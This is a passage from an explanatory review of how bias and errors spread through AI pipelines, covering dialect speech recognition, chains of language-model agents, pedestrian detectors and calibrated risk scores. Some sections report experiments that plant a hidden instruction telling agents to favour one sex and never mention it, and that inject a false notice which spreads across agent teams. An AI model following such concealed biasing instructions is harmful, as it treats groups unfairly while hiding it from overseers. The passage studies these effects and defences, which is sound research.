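Ginjala and colleagues' test included several recognisers that contain a language model first trained on written text, and it found no sign that these had larger racial gaps. Larger gaps might be expected because most written text is in standard English, so these systems could "correct" dialect speech into something the speaker did not say. In the best of them, the highest error rate for any ethnic group was 2.3 times the lowest, compared with 3.1 to 4.0 times in the three versions of Whisper, which learned its language from transcripts. But the systems also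 differ in how they process sound and in their training data, and everyone read the same standard sentences, so the language models had little dialect grammar to "correct".

Garg, Huo and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English with Audio Classification*, measured a gap in a Google recogniser for short voice queries before and after fine-tuning. Only about 5% of the recogniser's human-transcribed training data came from the southern states, and a classifier labelled 2% of that portion as African American English. They used the classifier and rough location data to find about 8.4 million more queries in the dialect. They then had a larger model transcribe these queries and fine-tuned the recogniser on the transcripts.

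| | Error rate, mainstream English | Error rate, African American English | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 5.2% | 6.5% | 25% |
| Fine-tuned on all the new data | 5.2% | 6.0% | 15% |
| Fine-tuned on southern data only | 5.5% | 6.1% | 11% |

Fine-tuning on all the new data removed about two fifths of the relative gap without worsening results for speakers of mainstream English. On a second set of queries, from large cities across the country, the gap started wider and fell only from 54% to 45%.

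The model trained on the southern data had the smallest gap, so Garg and colleagues regard that data as the most useful. But this model was slightly worse for both groups than the one trained on all the data, and its gap is smaller partly because its errors on mainstream English increased. The researchers also used the same classifier to select the training data and the test queries. If it misses some speakers of African American English, they are missing from both the new training data and the test of whether the training helped them.

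## Do chains of language-model agents amplify bias?

An agent here is a language model with a role, such as analyst or judge, that reads other agents' messages and writes its own. Unlike a classifier, which passes on a label, an agent passes on text that can include the reasons for a conclusion. A later agent can spot a weak argument and reject it, but it can also take the conclusion as evidence and repeat it with more confidence.

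*Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* (Li, Gao and Wang, 2026) gives an example that looks like the second case. Four agents in a row considered three equally qualified applicants for a US work visa, aged 40, 60 and 90. Each agent divided 100% between the applicants according to who should have priority, and gave a reason. At first, an agent gave them 40%, 30% and 30% respectively. The researchers then added a hint to the prompt, a sentence about young people often being behind innovative achievements. The first agent now gave the 40-year-old 60%, and the other three each gave him 70%. Most of the change therefore came from the hint, and the chain added 10 points. The later agents saw the hint too, so they may have added those 10 points in direct response to it.

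### Opinions that harden along a chain

The visa case is one of 70 scenarios in which three people differ only in age, gender and race, so an impartial agent would give each a third. For each of eight models, Li and colleagues linked four copies in a chain. Each copy read the question and the reasoning of all the copies before it.

They measured how uneven each answer was with the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. In their worked examples, a split of 60, 20 and 20 scores 0.27, and a split of 70, 20 and 10 scores 0.40. With three options, this is two thirds of the gap between the highest and lowest probability, so the average scores convert back into that gap:

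| Model | Gap at the first agent | Gap at the fourth agent |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 40 points | 58 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15 points | 24 points |
| GPT-4o | 12 points | 16 points |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 22 points | 18 points |

The gap grew by 22% to 65% in seven of the eight chains and shrank by 20% in the chain of Gemini 1.5 Pro agents. Most opinions still hardened, even though the agents passed on probabilities as well as reasons.

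This shows that later agents became more decided, which is different from becoming more biased against a group. A chain that favoured a young woman in one scenario and an old man in the next would score as high as one that always favoured the young. One chain, built from DeepSeek-V3, did favour younger people, women and Black people in its final choices. But Li and colleagues don't compare these choices with the first agent's, so the first agent may already have favoured the same groups. They also prompted the agents to consider age, race and gender and to decide who should have priority, which strongly encourages an unequal answer.

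Mixing models, which could have different prejudices, does not necessarily stop bias from growing. *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (2026) cites Li and colleagues' work as evidence that a chain of mixed models amplifies bias. Li and colleagues actually tested a layered network, in which every agent passed its answer to every agent in the next layer, and ran it four times in a row. By the end, the Gini coefficient was 2.04 times its starting value with GPT-4o-mini alone, 1.20 times with DeepSeek-R1 alone and 1.44 times with both.

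These ratios don't show the starting points. DeepSeek-R1's answers started about three times as uneven as GPT-4o-mini's, so they were still more uneven at the end. One pair of models is also weak evidence about diversity in general.

### Stereotypes in a group discussion

Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Cost of Intelligence*, tested directly for stereotypes, using questions with a correct answer of "unknown" and two stereotyped answers. In one question, agents had to say who got drunk at an office outing, knowing only the colleagues' nationalities. Four agents first answered alone and then discussed the question for up to four rounds. The researchers did not deliberately introduce bias in these tests, but they told many of the agents to represent a social group, sometimes one of the two groups in the question.

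They calculated three measures for each round:

- Emergence is the share of conversations in which a stereotyped answer appears for the first time.
- Propagation is the share of agents that switch to a stereotyped answer somebody has already given, out of those that could switch.
- Amplification is the number of agents giving stereotyped answers, divided by the number that did so before the discussion.

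Across many settings, emergence peaked above 70%, propagation above 80% and amplification above 3, but typical values were lower. Emergence and propagation were highest in the first round of discussion and then fell quickly, although later rounds rarely removed an established stereotype.

Nguyen and colleagues also counted the conversations that ended without a stereotyped answer from any agent. Here are the results for GPT-4.1-mini on one of their three question sets:

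| | Agents represent the groups in the question | Agents represent no group |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 86.4% | 93.1% |
| Four agents, cooperation | 84.3% | 93.1% |
| Four agents, debate | 77.6% | 92.8% |
| Four agents, competition | 26.7% | 86.5% |

The lower figures for teams are not evidence that communication amplifies bias, although the paper takes them as a sign that it can. A team of four has four chances to give a stereotyped answer. Suppose the four agents never talked and each was as reliable as the single agent in the first column. Then 86% of conversations would be free of stereotypes if the agents all failed on the same questions, 56% if their errors were independent, and 46% if their failures never overlapped. The results for cooperation and debate lie inside this range, so they could arise without any communication.

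Competition did cause harm, because 26.7% is lower than any result four agents of this quality could produce without communicating. One likely reason is that the instructions told each agent that its main goal was to argue for its own group's answer, although the correct answer favoured neither group.

The amplification measure ranks the three styles differently. With one of OpenAI's small models, stereotyped answers more than doubled during cooperation and debate but fell slightly during competition. With Qwen-2.5-7B, by contrast, they more than tripled during competition. The measure reflects change relative to the starting count, so going from 5 stereotyped answers to 10 counts as doubling, while going from 60 to 55 counts as an improvement.

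Limiting what agents saw of each other's answers reduced bias, and a chain was the safest of the four layouts tested. In a cooperative team of five GPT-4o-mini agents, 81.8% of conversations were free of stereotypes when every agent saw all the others' answers, compared with 86.9% when the agents formed a chain. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 70.7% and 83.9%.

The agents in a team were all copies of one model, so they may have agreed because they started with the same prejudices. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that shared stereotypes explain why most of the spreading happens in the first round. A useful control would ask each agent the same question again without showing it the other agents' answers, because any change that also appears in the control is not an effect of communication.

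### How errors in general grow

More research exists on ordinary errors in teams of agents than on bias. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, with the same tools and computing budget for each arrangement. Their most striking figure is that errors grew 17.2 times when agents worked independently. The last column below compares failure rates, calculated from the average success rates:

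| Arrangement | Error growth in the logs | Tasks solved | Failures, relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent agents, results joined without checking | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Agents that debate with each other | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| A coordinator, plus some direct exchange | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |
| A coordinator that checks all results | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |

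The larger numbers, including 17.2, come from an analysis of the agents' logs and are estimates of the extra work that poor coordination caused. They cannot be ratios of failed tasks, because single agents already failed 53% of the tasks and no team could fail even twice as often. Kim and colleagues report that teams failed about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents, slightly more than the average success rates imply. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) derives a limit for agents, that a team of n fails at most n times as often as one, which is the same kind of limit Aksu derived for pipelines without recovery.

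Factual errors also fell by 22.7% on average in the three arrangements where agents or a coordinator checked the work, and by 31.4% in financial analysis. With independent agents, they rose by 4.6%. How well teams performed depended heavily on the task. A team with a coordinator did 81% better than a single agent at financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, but 50% worse at a planning game in which each step depends on the last.

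In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put a single error, an outdated notice about a data source, into the first agent's instructions and counted how many agents came to rely on it. In five of the six agent frameworks they tested, every agent eventually did, even in some teams that included a reviewer. The error spread one agent at a time in chains, but reached nearly all agents within three steps in networks where every agent read everything.

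Repetition explains the speed. In Xie and colleagues' model, an agent that hears the claim from k others adopts it with probability

1 − (1 − β)ᵏ

where β is the chance that one message is convincing. They estimated β at 0.37 for networks where everyone reads everything. One colleague then convinces an agent 37% of the time, and three colleagues do so 75% of the time, although all three may be repeating the same source.

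How far an error spreads also depends on where it starts. In two frameworks with a central coordinator, an error planted in the coordinator reached all the agents, but one planted in an ordinary worker reached only 10% to 16% of them. Agents could also resist a false claim that had no authority behind it. When Xie and colleagues put such a claim into an ordinary message, it reached the final result in at most 3% of runs in one chain framework, but in up to 47% of runs in another.

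None of this involves groups of people. An error spreads in the same way whoever it concerns, so a gap between groups would arise if errors started more often for one group, or if agents were less likely to question errors about that group.

### Planting a bias in one agent or several

Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, introduced a bias between female and male students and measured the final output. The task was to predict who would fail. They used two public datasets on secondary school students, one with 395 records for mathematics and the other with 649 for Portuguese.

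They compared three pipelines:

1. One agent predicts each student's result.
2. An explanation agent first describes the patterns in the data, and the prediction agent reads this description.
3. A conventional statistical model also makes a prediction. If it disagrees with the prediction agent about whether a student will fail, a judge agent reads both predictions, the description and the student's record, and decides.

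To bias an agent, the researchers added an instruction to treat one sex much more favourably in borderline cases, while still aiming for accuracy, and never to mention this. They then compared the results with those of the same pipeline without the instruction. Their score, Favor Bias Strength, is

(b₁ − r₁) + (r₂ − b₂)

where b is a group's predicted failure rate without the instruction, r is the rate with it, group 1 is the favoured group and group 2 is the other. Suppose the pipeline originally predicts that 30% of each group will fail. If the instruction changes this to 20% for the favoured group and 35% for the other, the score is 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15, or 15 percentage points. It is simply the change in the gap between the two failure rates.

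Susceptibility varied widely between the five models. When both agents in the second pipeline had the instruction to favour female students in mathematics, the shift was 50 points with Gemini 3 and 13 with GPT-5.4. Here are the averages across the models, in percentage points:

| Pipeline and biased agents | Maths, favour female | Maths, favour male | Portuguese, favour female | Portuguese, favour male |
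|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, biased | 24.6 | 9.5 | 5.9 | 15.9 |
| Two agents, predictor biased | 20.5 | 15.6 | 6.6 | 11.9 |
| Two agents, both biased | 22.5 | 13.4 | 2.9 | 11.3 |
| With judge, predictor biased | 5.4 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| With judge, all three agents biased | 15.7 | 6.8 | 5.9 | 7.4 |

The results from the two-agent pipeline give little evidence that chaining agents amplifies bias. In three of the four columns, two biased agents produced a smaller shift than one biased agent working alone. Biasing the explanation agent as well as the predictor increased the average shift in only one column.

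In the pipeline with a judge, biasing all three agents had a much larger effect than biasing only the predictor. The effects of biasing each agent roughly added up. On average, biasing the agents together produced a shift of 15.7 points, while the shifts from biasing them one at a time summed to 15.3. Wu and colleagues report that the joint effect exceeded the sum, but this was true for only two of the five models. The difference was clearest for Gemini 3 in mathematics, where the joint shift was 36.6 points and the separate shifts summed to 18.8.

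The samples are also small. The researchers kept a fifth of the records for testing, or 79 students in mathematics. If half of them are female, changing the prediction for one student moves the score by about 2.5 points.

A planted instruction is also a poor model of the gap in the worked example. It specifies which group to favour, so the score partly measures how closely a model follows a bad instruction. The classifier in the health service has no such instruction. It misses people because it misinterprets their messages, and a later agent may misinterpret them too. The score would not detect this problem because, like statistical parity, it does not use the true outcomes.

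### Judges and auditors

The judge was the most effective remedy in Wu and colleagues' experiment. When only the predictor was biased in favour of female students in mathematics, the judge reduced the shift by 74%, from 20.5 points in the two-agent pipeline to 5.4.

They attribute this to cases where the predictor and the statistical model agree, because the pipeline then uses the statistical model's probability. But in those cases both models make the same pass-or-fail prediction, so using one instead of the other doesn't change who is predicted to fail. The improvement more likely comes from the disagreements, where an unbiased judge can overrule the biased predictor. This would also explain why the protection weakens when the judge is biased too.

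The statistical model is useful here because no prompt can bias it. It can still learn a bias from the school records, and the score would not reflect that bias either, because the bias would be the same with and without the planted instruction.

A judge can also be another language model that reads the first one's reasoning. In *Chain-of-Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested this with distractions unrelated to social groups, such as a note that experts recommend option B or that the user prefers it. Qwen2.5-72B answered first, and an auditor then gave the final answer. The auditor was not told that the question might contain a misleading hint.

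Without an auditor, Qwen answered 80.5% of questions correctly. Accuracy rose to 82.4% with GPT-4o as the auditor, and to 88.4% when each kind of hint was assigned the auditor that had worked best on earlier examples of it. Nearly all of the extra gain over GPT-4o came from questions where the user stated a preference. A real service often could not choose the auditor this way, because it would not know which kind of hint a question contains.

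The wrong auditor greatly reduced accuracy. On questions with a hint about what most people chose, Qwen alone scored 83% and Kimi-K2.5 alone scored 87.5%, but the score was only 40% when Kimi audited Qwen. Accepting every answer from Qwen would have given 83%, so Kimi must have replaced many correct answers with wrong ones. A model's own resistance to bias was therefore a poor predictor of how well it audited.

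Auditors from another company did not always score higher than auditors from the same company. When experts seemed to favour an answer, GPT-4o auditing the large Qwen model scored 83%, while the large Qwen model auditing a smaller Qwen scored 74%. When the user had stated a preference, the all-Qwen pair scored 72.5% and the mixed pair 64%.

Other kinds of checking have reduced bias or error too. Li and colleagues tested chains in which the third agent, a "reflector", evaluated the others' judgements. In six of eight chains the reflector's answers were more even than those of the agent before it, and in three they were more even than the first agent's. When a fourth agent then summarized the discussion, the answers became less even in all eight chains. Ending with the reflector might have worked better, but they did not test that. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments with planted bias, the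 best of five defences was to add agents that represented no social group. Xie and colleagues built a filter that splits each message into claims and blocks those that contradict confirmed facts. It kept the planted error out of the final result in at least 89% of runs.

None of these experiments measured whether a reviewer catches mistakes equally often for each group. Suppose the health service adds an agent that rereads the unflagged messages. The classifier missed 30 people in need in group A and 160 in group B:

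| | True positive rate, A | True positive rate, B | Gap | Ratio of misses, B to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 90% | 60% | 30 points | 4 |
| Reviewer finds half the missed people in each group | 95% | 80% | 15 points | 4 |
| Reviewer finds 80% of them in A and 20% in B | 98% | 68% | 30 points | 16 |

The last row shows what could happen if the reviewer also struggled with group B's dialect. The reviewer would find 56 more people in need and improve the service for both groups, but the gap would still be 30 points, and the service would be 16 times as likely to miss a person in need in group B as one in group A.

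## Does passing on uncertainty lead to better decisions?

A hard label leaves out how likely the answer is and what else it could have been. Suppose a woman writes to the health service in group B's dialect, and a translation component finds three possible readings of her message:

| Reading | Probability of this reading | Chance of urgent need if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Her back aches as usual | 40% | 10% |
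| The pain has moved to her chest | 35% | 90% |
| She can't get out of bed | 25% | 80% |

If the component passes on only its best guess, the classifier gets a message about an ordinary backache and puts the chance of urgent need at 10%. Weighing each reading by its probability gives about 56%:

0.40 × 0.10 + 0.35 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.555

The general rule is

P(final answer) = sum over all upstream answers of P(upstream answer) × P(final answer, given that upstream answer)

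If the probabilities are right and the readings keep everything that matters in the message, no other way of combining the two components makes fewer mistakes than passing on the uncertainty. But passing it on often doesn't change the decision. If all three readings had pointed to urgent need, the best guess alone would have led to the same visit.

### Four ways to pass on an answer

Three readings are easy to weigh, but the number of possible parses of a sentence grows exponentially with its length. Finkel and colleagues, who wanted to stop parsing errors from spreading, compared the practical options in 2006:

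| What a component passes on | Cost | What gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Its best guess | One run of each component | Every alternative |
| Its k most likely answers | Up to k runs of the next component, and often a difficult new search algorithm | Everything outside the list |
| A random sample of N answers | N runs of each later component, and usually a small change to the code | Some unlikely answers, by chance |
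| The full distribution | Exponential in the worst case, and often a redesign of every later component | Nothing |

A list of the k most likely answers has several drawbacks, even though it may seem better than a random sample of the same size. In one set of experiments, the parser could reach the same parse by different routes, so a list of 50 results contained only about 25 different parses. Each stage of a pipeline also cuts the list back to k, so by the end of a long pipeline the remaining candidates may all come from one or two of the original answers. A component that takes input from three others, each with 50 candidates, has 125,000 combinations to try.

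Sampling avoids these problems. It works like this:

1. Put the components in order, so that each one runs after those whose output it needs.
2. Draw one answer from the first component at random, using the probabilities that the component gives to its answers.
3. Feed that answer to the next component and draw one of its answers in the same way, and so on to the end.
4. Repeat the whole pass many times.
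5. Choose the final answer that came up most often, and ignore the intermediate ones.

For the woman's message, about 28 of 50 passes would end in "urgent", but the vote would still go wrong by chance about one time in five. A wrong vote is likely only when the two answers are almost equally probable, so it adds little error on average. Finkel and colleagues cite a proof that, under mild assumptions, the extra error from using N samples shrinks in proportion to 1/N. The number of samples needed doesn't depend on the length of the pipeline.

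### Real but small gains

Finkel and colleagues tried sampling on two tasks. The first was textual entailment, deciding whether one passage implies another. For instance, a report that coffee may reduce the risk of disease implies that drinking coffee has health benefits. Their pipeline tagged the names in each passage, parsed the sentences and then decided. On 800 pairs of passages, where guessing would get 50%, sampling raised accuracy from 59.13% to 60.88%.

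The gain is 14 more correct answers out of 800. Luck could account for some of it, since a single accuracy score on 800 pairs has a standard error of about 1.7 points, although both methods were tested on the same pairs. A measure that also rewards a system for being more confident when it is right rose by slightly more, from 59.9% to 62.0%.

The other task was semantic role labelling, where the researchers also tried a list of the 50 most likely parses. The scores are F-measures for all roles:

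| Test text | Best guess | List of 50 | 50 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the parser's training data | 76.6 | 77.2 | 77.3 |
| Unfamiliar | 63.4 | 64.7 | 64.6 |

Sampling added 0.7 points on familiar text and about 1.2 on unfamiliar text, and the list did about as well. The gain was useful, since the four best systems at a competition the year before were within 1 point of each other on the unfamiliar text. But it was small compared with the 11.2 points a related system had lost to parsing errors.

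One reason is that the test passed on only some of the uncertainty. The entailment system still used only the best match between the two passages, because that step had no probabilities to sample from. A more basic reason is that sampling adds no information. If the parser gives the correct parse a probability of 5%, that parse gets about 5% of the votes. Information also flows only forwards, so a parse that makes no sense at the role-labelling step still keeps all its votes. Finkel and colleagues suggested letting later components revise earlier probabilities, but left this for future work.

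The larger gain on unfamiliar text fits the paper's explanation that the parser's best guess is wrong more often there. Text in a dialect that was rare in the training data is also unfamiliar, so speakers of that dialect might gain more than average from this method, provided the component's probabilities are accurate for their dialect.

### Which pedestrians do detectors miss?

A self-driving car has to decide many times a second how much to rely on a doubtful detection. Its detector also makes more mistakes with some people than with others. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, tested eight pedestrian detectors on street images from Europe and the United States, after labelling about 19,500 adults and 600 children by hand. The detectors missed far more of the children:

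| | Adults missed | Children missed | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight detectors | 23.8% | 43.9% | 20.1 points | 1.8 |
| Cascade RCNN (fewest adults missed) | 5.1% | 26.6% | 21.4 points | 5.2 |
| PRNet (most adults missed) | 44.7% | 61.3% | 16.6 points | 1.4 |

A more accurate detector therefore did not mean a smaller gap. Size is a likely cause, because children take up less of the image and the people the detectors missed also tended to appear small.

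The detectors had no clear overall gap by skin tone, missing 30.2% of light-skinned people and 29.7% of dark-skinned people in the one dataset with enough of both. Three of the four general-purpose detectors did miss light-skinned people significantly more often, by 2 to 4 percentage points, but none of the four specialized pedestrian detectors had a significant gap. The detectors missed women and men at almost the same rate by day, but at night they missed 36.6% of women and 33.2% of men.

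Results from other tests are similar for children but not for skin tone. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake, 2024) tested a newer type of detector on a large collection of photographs. The detector generally did better on people with lighter skin, but among photographs in which everyone had the same skin tone, it did better on people with darker skin by most measures. In a driving simulator, where the pedestrian could be changed without changing the street, skin tone and gender made little difference, but the detector consistently did worse on children.

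These are error rates for single images, and a car's camera captures the same pedestrian many times. If misses were independent from one image to the next, five images in a row would leave 1.6% of children and 0.08% of adults undetected. The difference would shrink to about 1.5 percentage points, but the ratio would grow from 1.8 to about 22. Misses are unlikely to be independent, because a child who is small and far away in one image still is in the next. In the simulator, the gap between children and adults disappeared at close range, so a car might detect a child late instead of never. At 50 km/h, a one-second delay leaves the car 14 metres less in which to brake.

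### From a detection to a path

If the detector misses a pedestrian completely, the planner has no object to avoid and may choose a path through where the person is standing. Uncertainty estimates for the objects it did detect cannot help with this.

A planner can still use an uncertain detection, but the object's type matters because cars, cyclists and pedestrians move differently. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Pathiraja and colleagues cite a report that the system labelled her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle, with a different prediction of her path each time. If a system instead passed on class probabilities, such as 50% pedestrian and 40% cyclist, a later component could account for several kinds of movement at once.

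The position is uncertain too. Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, built a planner that turns this uncertainty into space:

1. For each nearby road user, a predictor forecasts several possible futures. Each has a probability, an expected position at every moment and a spread around that position.
2. For every future and moment, the planner computes an ellipse that contains the road user's centre with a chosen probability.
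3. It enlarges the ellipse by the dimensions of the two vehicles, which gives a keep-out zone.
4. It searches for a smooth path that follows the route and stays out of every zone.

The planner commits only to its next move and keeps a separate continuation for each possible future. If the spread is the same in all directions, with standard deviation σ, the ellipse is a circle with radius

σ × √(−2 × ln(1 − p))

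where p is the chosen probability. For p = 95% the radius is 2.45σ, so a standard deviation of half a metre gives a radius of 1.2 metres, and one of 2 metres gives 4.9. An overconfident forecast lets the car pass too close, and one with too much spread may leave it nowhere to go.

Many cars lose this information before it reaches the planner. Ivanovic, Lin and colleagues (2021) report in *Propagating State Uncertainty Through Trajectory Forecasting* that detectors typically pass only each object's most likely position to the predictor. They found that adding the uncertainty as an extra input did not solve the problem. Training usually rewards a predictor for giving a high probability to the place where the road user ends up. The predictor scores best when it concentrates its probability in a tiny region around that exact point, so training encourages overconfidence however uncertain the input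 is.

A component has to learn how to use the uncertainty it receives. Ivanovic and colleagues therefore added a penalty for forecasts whose spread doesn't match the uncertainty in the tracked positions. They tested it with a real detector and tracker on recorded drives in Boston and Singapore. With Trajectron++, a widely used predictor, a region that should have contained 86% of vehicles' true positions three seconds later contained only about 15%. With the extra input and the penalty, it contained about 55%, and the average error in the predicted position fell from 3.7 to 3.1 metres. The forecasts were still far too confident.

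### The nuPlan experiment

Better forecasts don't necessarily lead to better driving, so Shah and colleagues tested their planner with two predictors, Trajectron++ and HAICU, on nuPlan, a simulation benchmark based on real traffic. The predictors have the same basic design, but HAICU can also use class probabilities. The tests were closed-loop, meaning the car's moves affected what happened next and other road users reacted to them. In an open-loop test, the car returns to its recorded position at every step, so a bad decision has no lasting effect.

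The researchers also included a simple baseline that assumes every road user keeps going at the same speed in the same direction. These are the results for forecasts 8 seconds ahead, with the typical spread calculated from the paper's entropy figures:

| | HAICU | Trajectron++ | Constant velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall driving score | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| Progress along the route, compared with a human driver | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.77 |
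| Error in final position, best of five forecasts | 12.4 m | 10.2 m | 9.1 m |
| Calibration error | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Typical spread (σ) | 1.0 m | 2.4 m | 0.14 m |

The 0.24 gap between the two learned predictors is more than three times its standard error. HAICU's lead over the constant-velocity baseline is only slightly larger than its standard error, so it may be due to chance. With forecasts 3 seconds ahead, the scores were 0.72, 0.64 and 0.70, and none of the differences is clear.

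HAICU's driving advantage must have come from its training, or from some other difference between the two trained models, rather than from class uncertainty passed on during the test. nuPlan doesn't provide class uncertainty, although both predictors had learned from another dataset that does.

Better calibration in the usual sense doesn't explain the result either, because the calibration errors were equal, and at 3 seconds HAICU's was slightly worse. Shah and colleagues point instead to a measure of how much probability a forecast gave to what happened. HAICU beat Trajectron++ on this measure, and they conclude that the measure predicts driving performance better than position accuracy does. The baseline doesn't fit this conclusion, because it was by far the worst on this measure, owing to its tiny, fixed spread, yet driving was better with it than with Trajectron++.

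The size of the keep-out zones looks like a simpler explanation. At 95% coverage, the typical spreads in the table give zones with a radius of about 2.3 metres for HAICU and 5.9 metres for Trajectron++, before adding the vehicles' dimensions. A car surrounded by zones that large would struggle to make progress.

A second experiment makes it possible to check this. The researchers multiplied the covariance, the squared measure of spread, by factors from 1/4 to 5 before passing it to the planner:

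| Covariance multiplied by | HAICU's score | Trajectron++'s score |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| 1/3 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Multiplying by 1/4 halves the spread, which brings Trajectron++ close to HAICU's original spread. Trajectron++'s score barely improved, so large zones can't be the main reason for its poor driving. Shah and colleagues think the zones were in the wrong places. In one of their example scenes, Trajectron++ didn't predict that a car behind might turn right, so the planner left that direction unprotected. Their explanation is plausible, but a few example scenes can't show how often the zones were misplaced.

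HAICU's forecasts were over-cautious, and it scored best when the researchers reduced the covariance to a third. However, its unscaled score was 0.73 here and 0.79 in the main experiment, so differences of this size may be noise. Reducing the covariance to a quarter, which made the zones smaller, raised progress from 0.60 to 0.70 but lowered the average time to collision, a measure of safety margin, from 3.2 to 2.3 seconds.

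The experiment is good evidence that the quality of a forecast's uncertainty affects driving, but weak evidence that passing on class probabilities helps at the moment of decision.

### Uncertainty that changes the path

Much of a self-driving car's uncertainty about its surroundings has no effect on where it should go. For example, the best path is the same whether a parked car on the far side of the road is 20 or 21 metres away. In *Not All Uncertainty Matters*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) use this idea to decide when a car should query a larger, slower model in the cloud.

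Their system resembles sampling through a language pipeline. It draws plausible positions for the detected objects, runs the planner on each resulting scene, and compares the cost of the path with the cost of a cautious path that allows for all the uncertainty. The average relative saving is the expected planning gain:

expected planning gain = average of (cautious cost − cost in the sampled scene) / cautious cost

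Suppose the cautious path has a penalty of 10, on a scale that combines straying from the route with hard braking and steering. In half of the sampled scenes, the obstacle is out of the way and the penalty falls to 6, a 40% reduction. In the rest, the obstacle is in the way and the penalty stays at 10. The expected gain is then 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.2. The car contacts the cloud only if this gain exceeds the penalty for the request and the delay. In simulation, the method made half as many unnecessary requests as asking at fixed intervals, and it shortened journeys among moving obstacles by up to 26%.

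The sampled scenes vary only the positions of objects that the detector has found. If it misses a child, the child appears in none of them, so the calculation can produce a gain of zero when help would matter most. A complete miss also leaves no low-confidence detection that could prompt a closer look.

None of these driving experiments, including those by Shah and colleagues and Chen and colleagues, reports separate outcomes for children and adults, or for any other groups of pedestrians. Li and colleagues and Pathiraja and colleagues measured detection, but without a planner. In 2024, Pathiraja and colleagues said the next step in their research was to study how detection errors affect the car's control, by demographic group and weather. A 20-point gap in detection is a good reason to expect a gap in safety, but we can't infer the size of the safety gap from it.

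### How a signal loses its meaning

In a self-driving car, uncertainty has a definite form, such as a spread in metres, but systems built from language models contain many kinds of signals of uncertainty. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveys these signals, which include the probabilities of individual words, disagreement between repeated answers, scores from a second model that checks the first, and phrases such as "I'm not certain".

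One of their examples is an assistant that answers staff questions about company policy. An employee asks whether she can approve an exception for a contractor's laptop. The retriever finds rules about employees but little about contractors, and this gap is a signal to search again. The model then drafts an answer with some level of confidence, which the system can use to decide whether to send the draft to a person. If it does, the reviewer may see a warning that the policy seems incomplete. By this point the uncertainty is about whether anyone has enough information to decide, rather than about the draft.

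Xia and colleagues describe three ways in which a signal can go wrong as it moves between components, even if it was accurate to begin with. The health service could run into all of them:

| Failure | What happens | Example in the health service |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic drift | The number no longer means what it did | Seven of ten repeated answers agree, and the planner reads this as a 70% chance that the answer is right |
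| Object drift | A later component applies the number to something else | The translator is 95% sure of its wording, and the planner takes the "not urgent" label to be 95% certain |
| Role mismatch | A later component uses the number for a decision it can't support | A score that is good enough to choose which messages a nurse reads first becomes the cut-off for who gets a visit |

Checking the translator's calibration would not reveal the object drift, because its wording may well be right 95% of the time and the classifier may still misjudge what those words imply. Someone has to check the number where the planner uses it, against the question the planner has to answer.

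Passing on more detail doesn't automatically solve this. Xia and colleagues note that a single score is easy to pass between components but carries little information about what it covers. Ranges of probabilities or structured reports preserve more, but the next component may have no way to use them. For example, if the translator reports all three readings of the woman's message but the classifier accepts only one text and one confidence score, the system has to discard the other two readings again. Xia and colleagues recommend that the agreed interface between components include the uncertainty, what it refers to, and which decisions it can support.

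Language-model agents can also exchange confidence levels during a debate and use them to weight each other's answers. This does not guarantee caution, as the visa example showed.

In the 2006 language pipelines, every number was the probability of an answer given an input, so the rules of probability determined how to combine them. A system has no such rule for combining a retriever's coverage score, a word probability and the phrase "probably urgent". Finding the conditions under which a combined signal stays calibrated is an open problem, according to Xia and colleagues.

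## Does calibrated uncertainty protect every group?

Even if a probability stays calibrated all the way to the planner, it can lead to the wrong decision for part of a group. Hoessly (2026), in *Why Decision Curves Go Above or Below Treat-All and Treat-None*, gives an example with 50 men and 50 women. A model puts each person's risk of illness at either 80% or 20%, and doctors treat everyone with a risk of at least 50%:

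| | People | Model's risk | True risk | Treated? | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 40 | 80% | 90% | Yes | Yes |
| Men | 10 | 80% | 40% | Yes | No |
| Men | 40 | 20% | 10% | No | Yes |
| Women | 10 | 20% | 60% | No | No |

The model is calibrated. Of the 50 people with a score of 80%, 40 will fall ill (36 women and 4 men), which is 80%. Of the other 50, 10 will (6 women and 4 men), which is 20%. Yet ten men get a treatment they should not get, and ten women who should get it do not.

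Doctors often judge such a model by its net benefit, which is the number of ill people treated minus a weighted count of the healthy people treated. The weight depends on the cut-off and is 1 at 50%. At that cut-off the model scores 40 − 10 = 30, while treating everybody or nobody scores 0. But among men it scores 4 − 6 = −2, so it would be better to treat no men. Among women it scores 36 − 4 = 32, while treating every woman would score 42 − 8 = 34. A doctor who treated every woman and no men would score 34, compared with 30 for a doctor who followed the model.

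When a score is calibrated, the average true risk among people above the cut-off equals their average score, so it can't be below the cut-off. Acting on the score is therefore at least as good, on average, as treating everybody or nobody. But this is guaranteed only for the whole population on which the score is calibrated. It may not hold for the men or the women separately, since each group is only half of that population.

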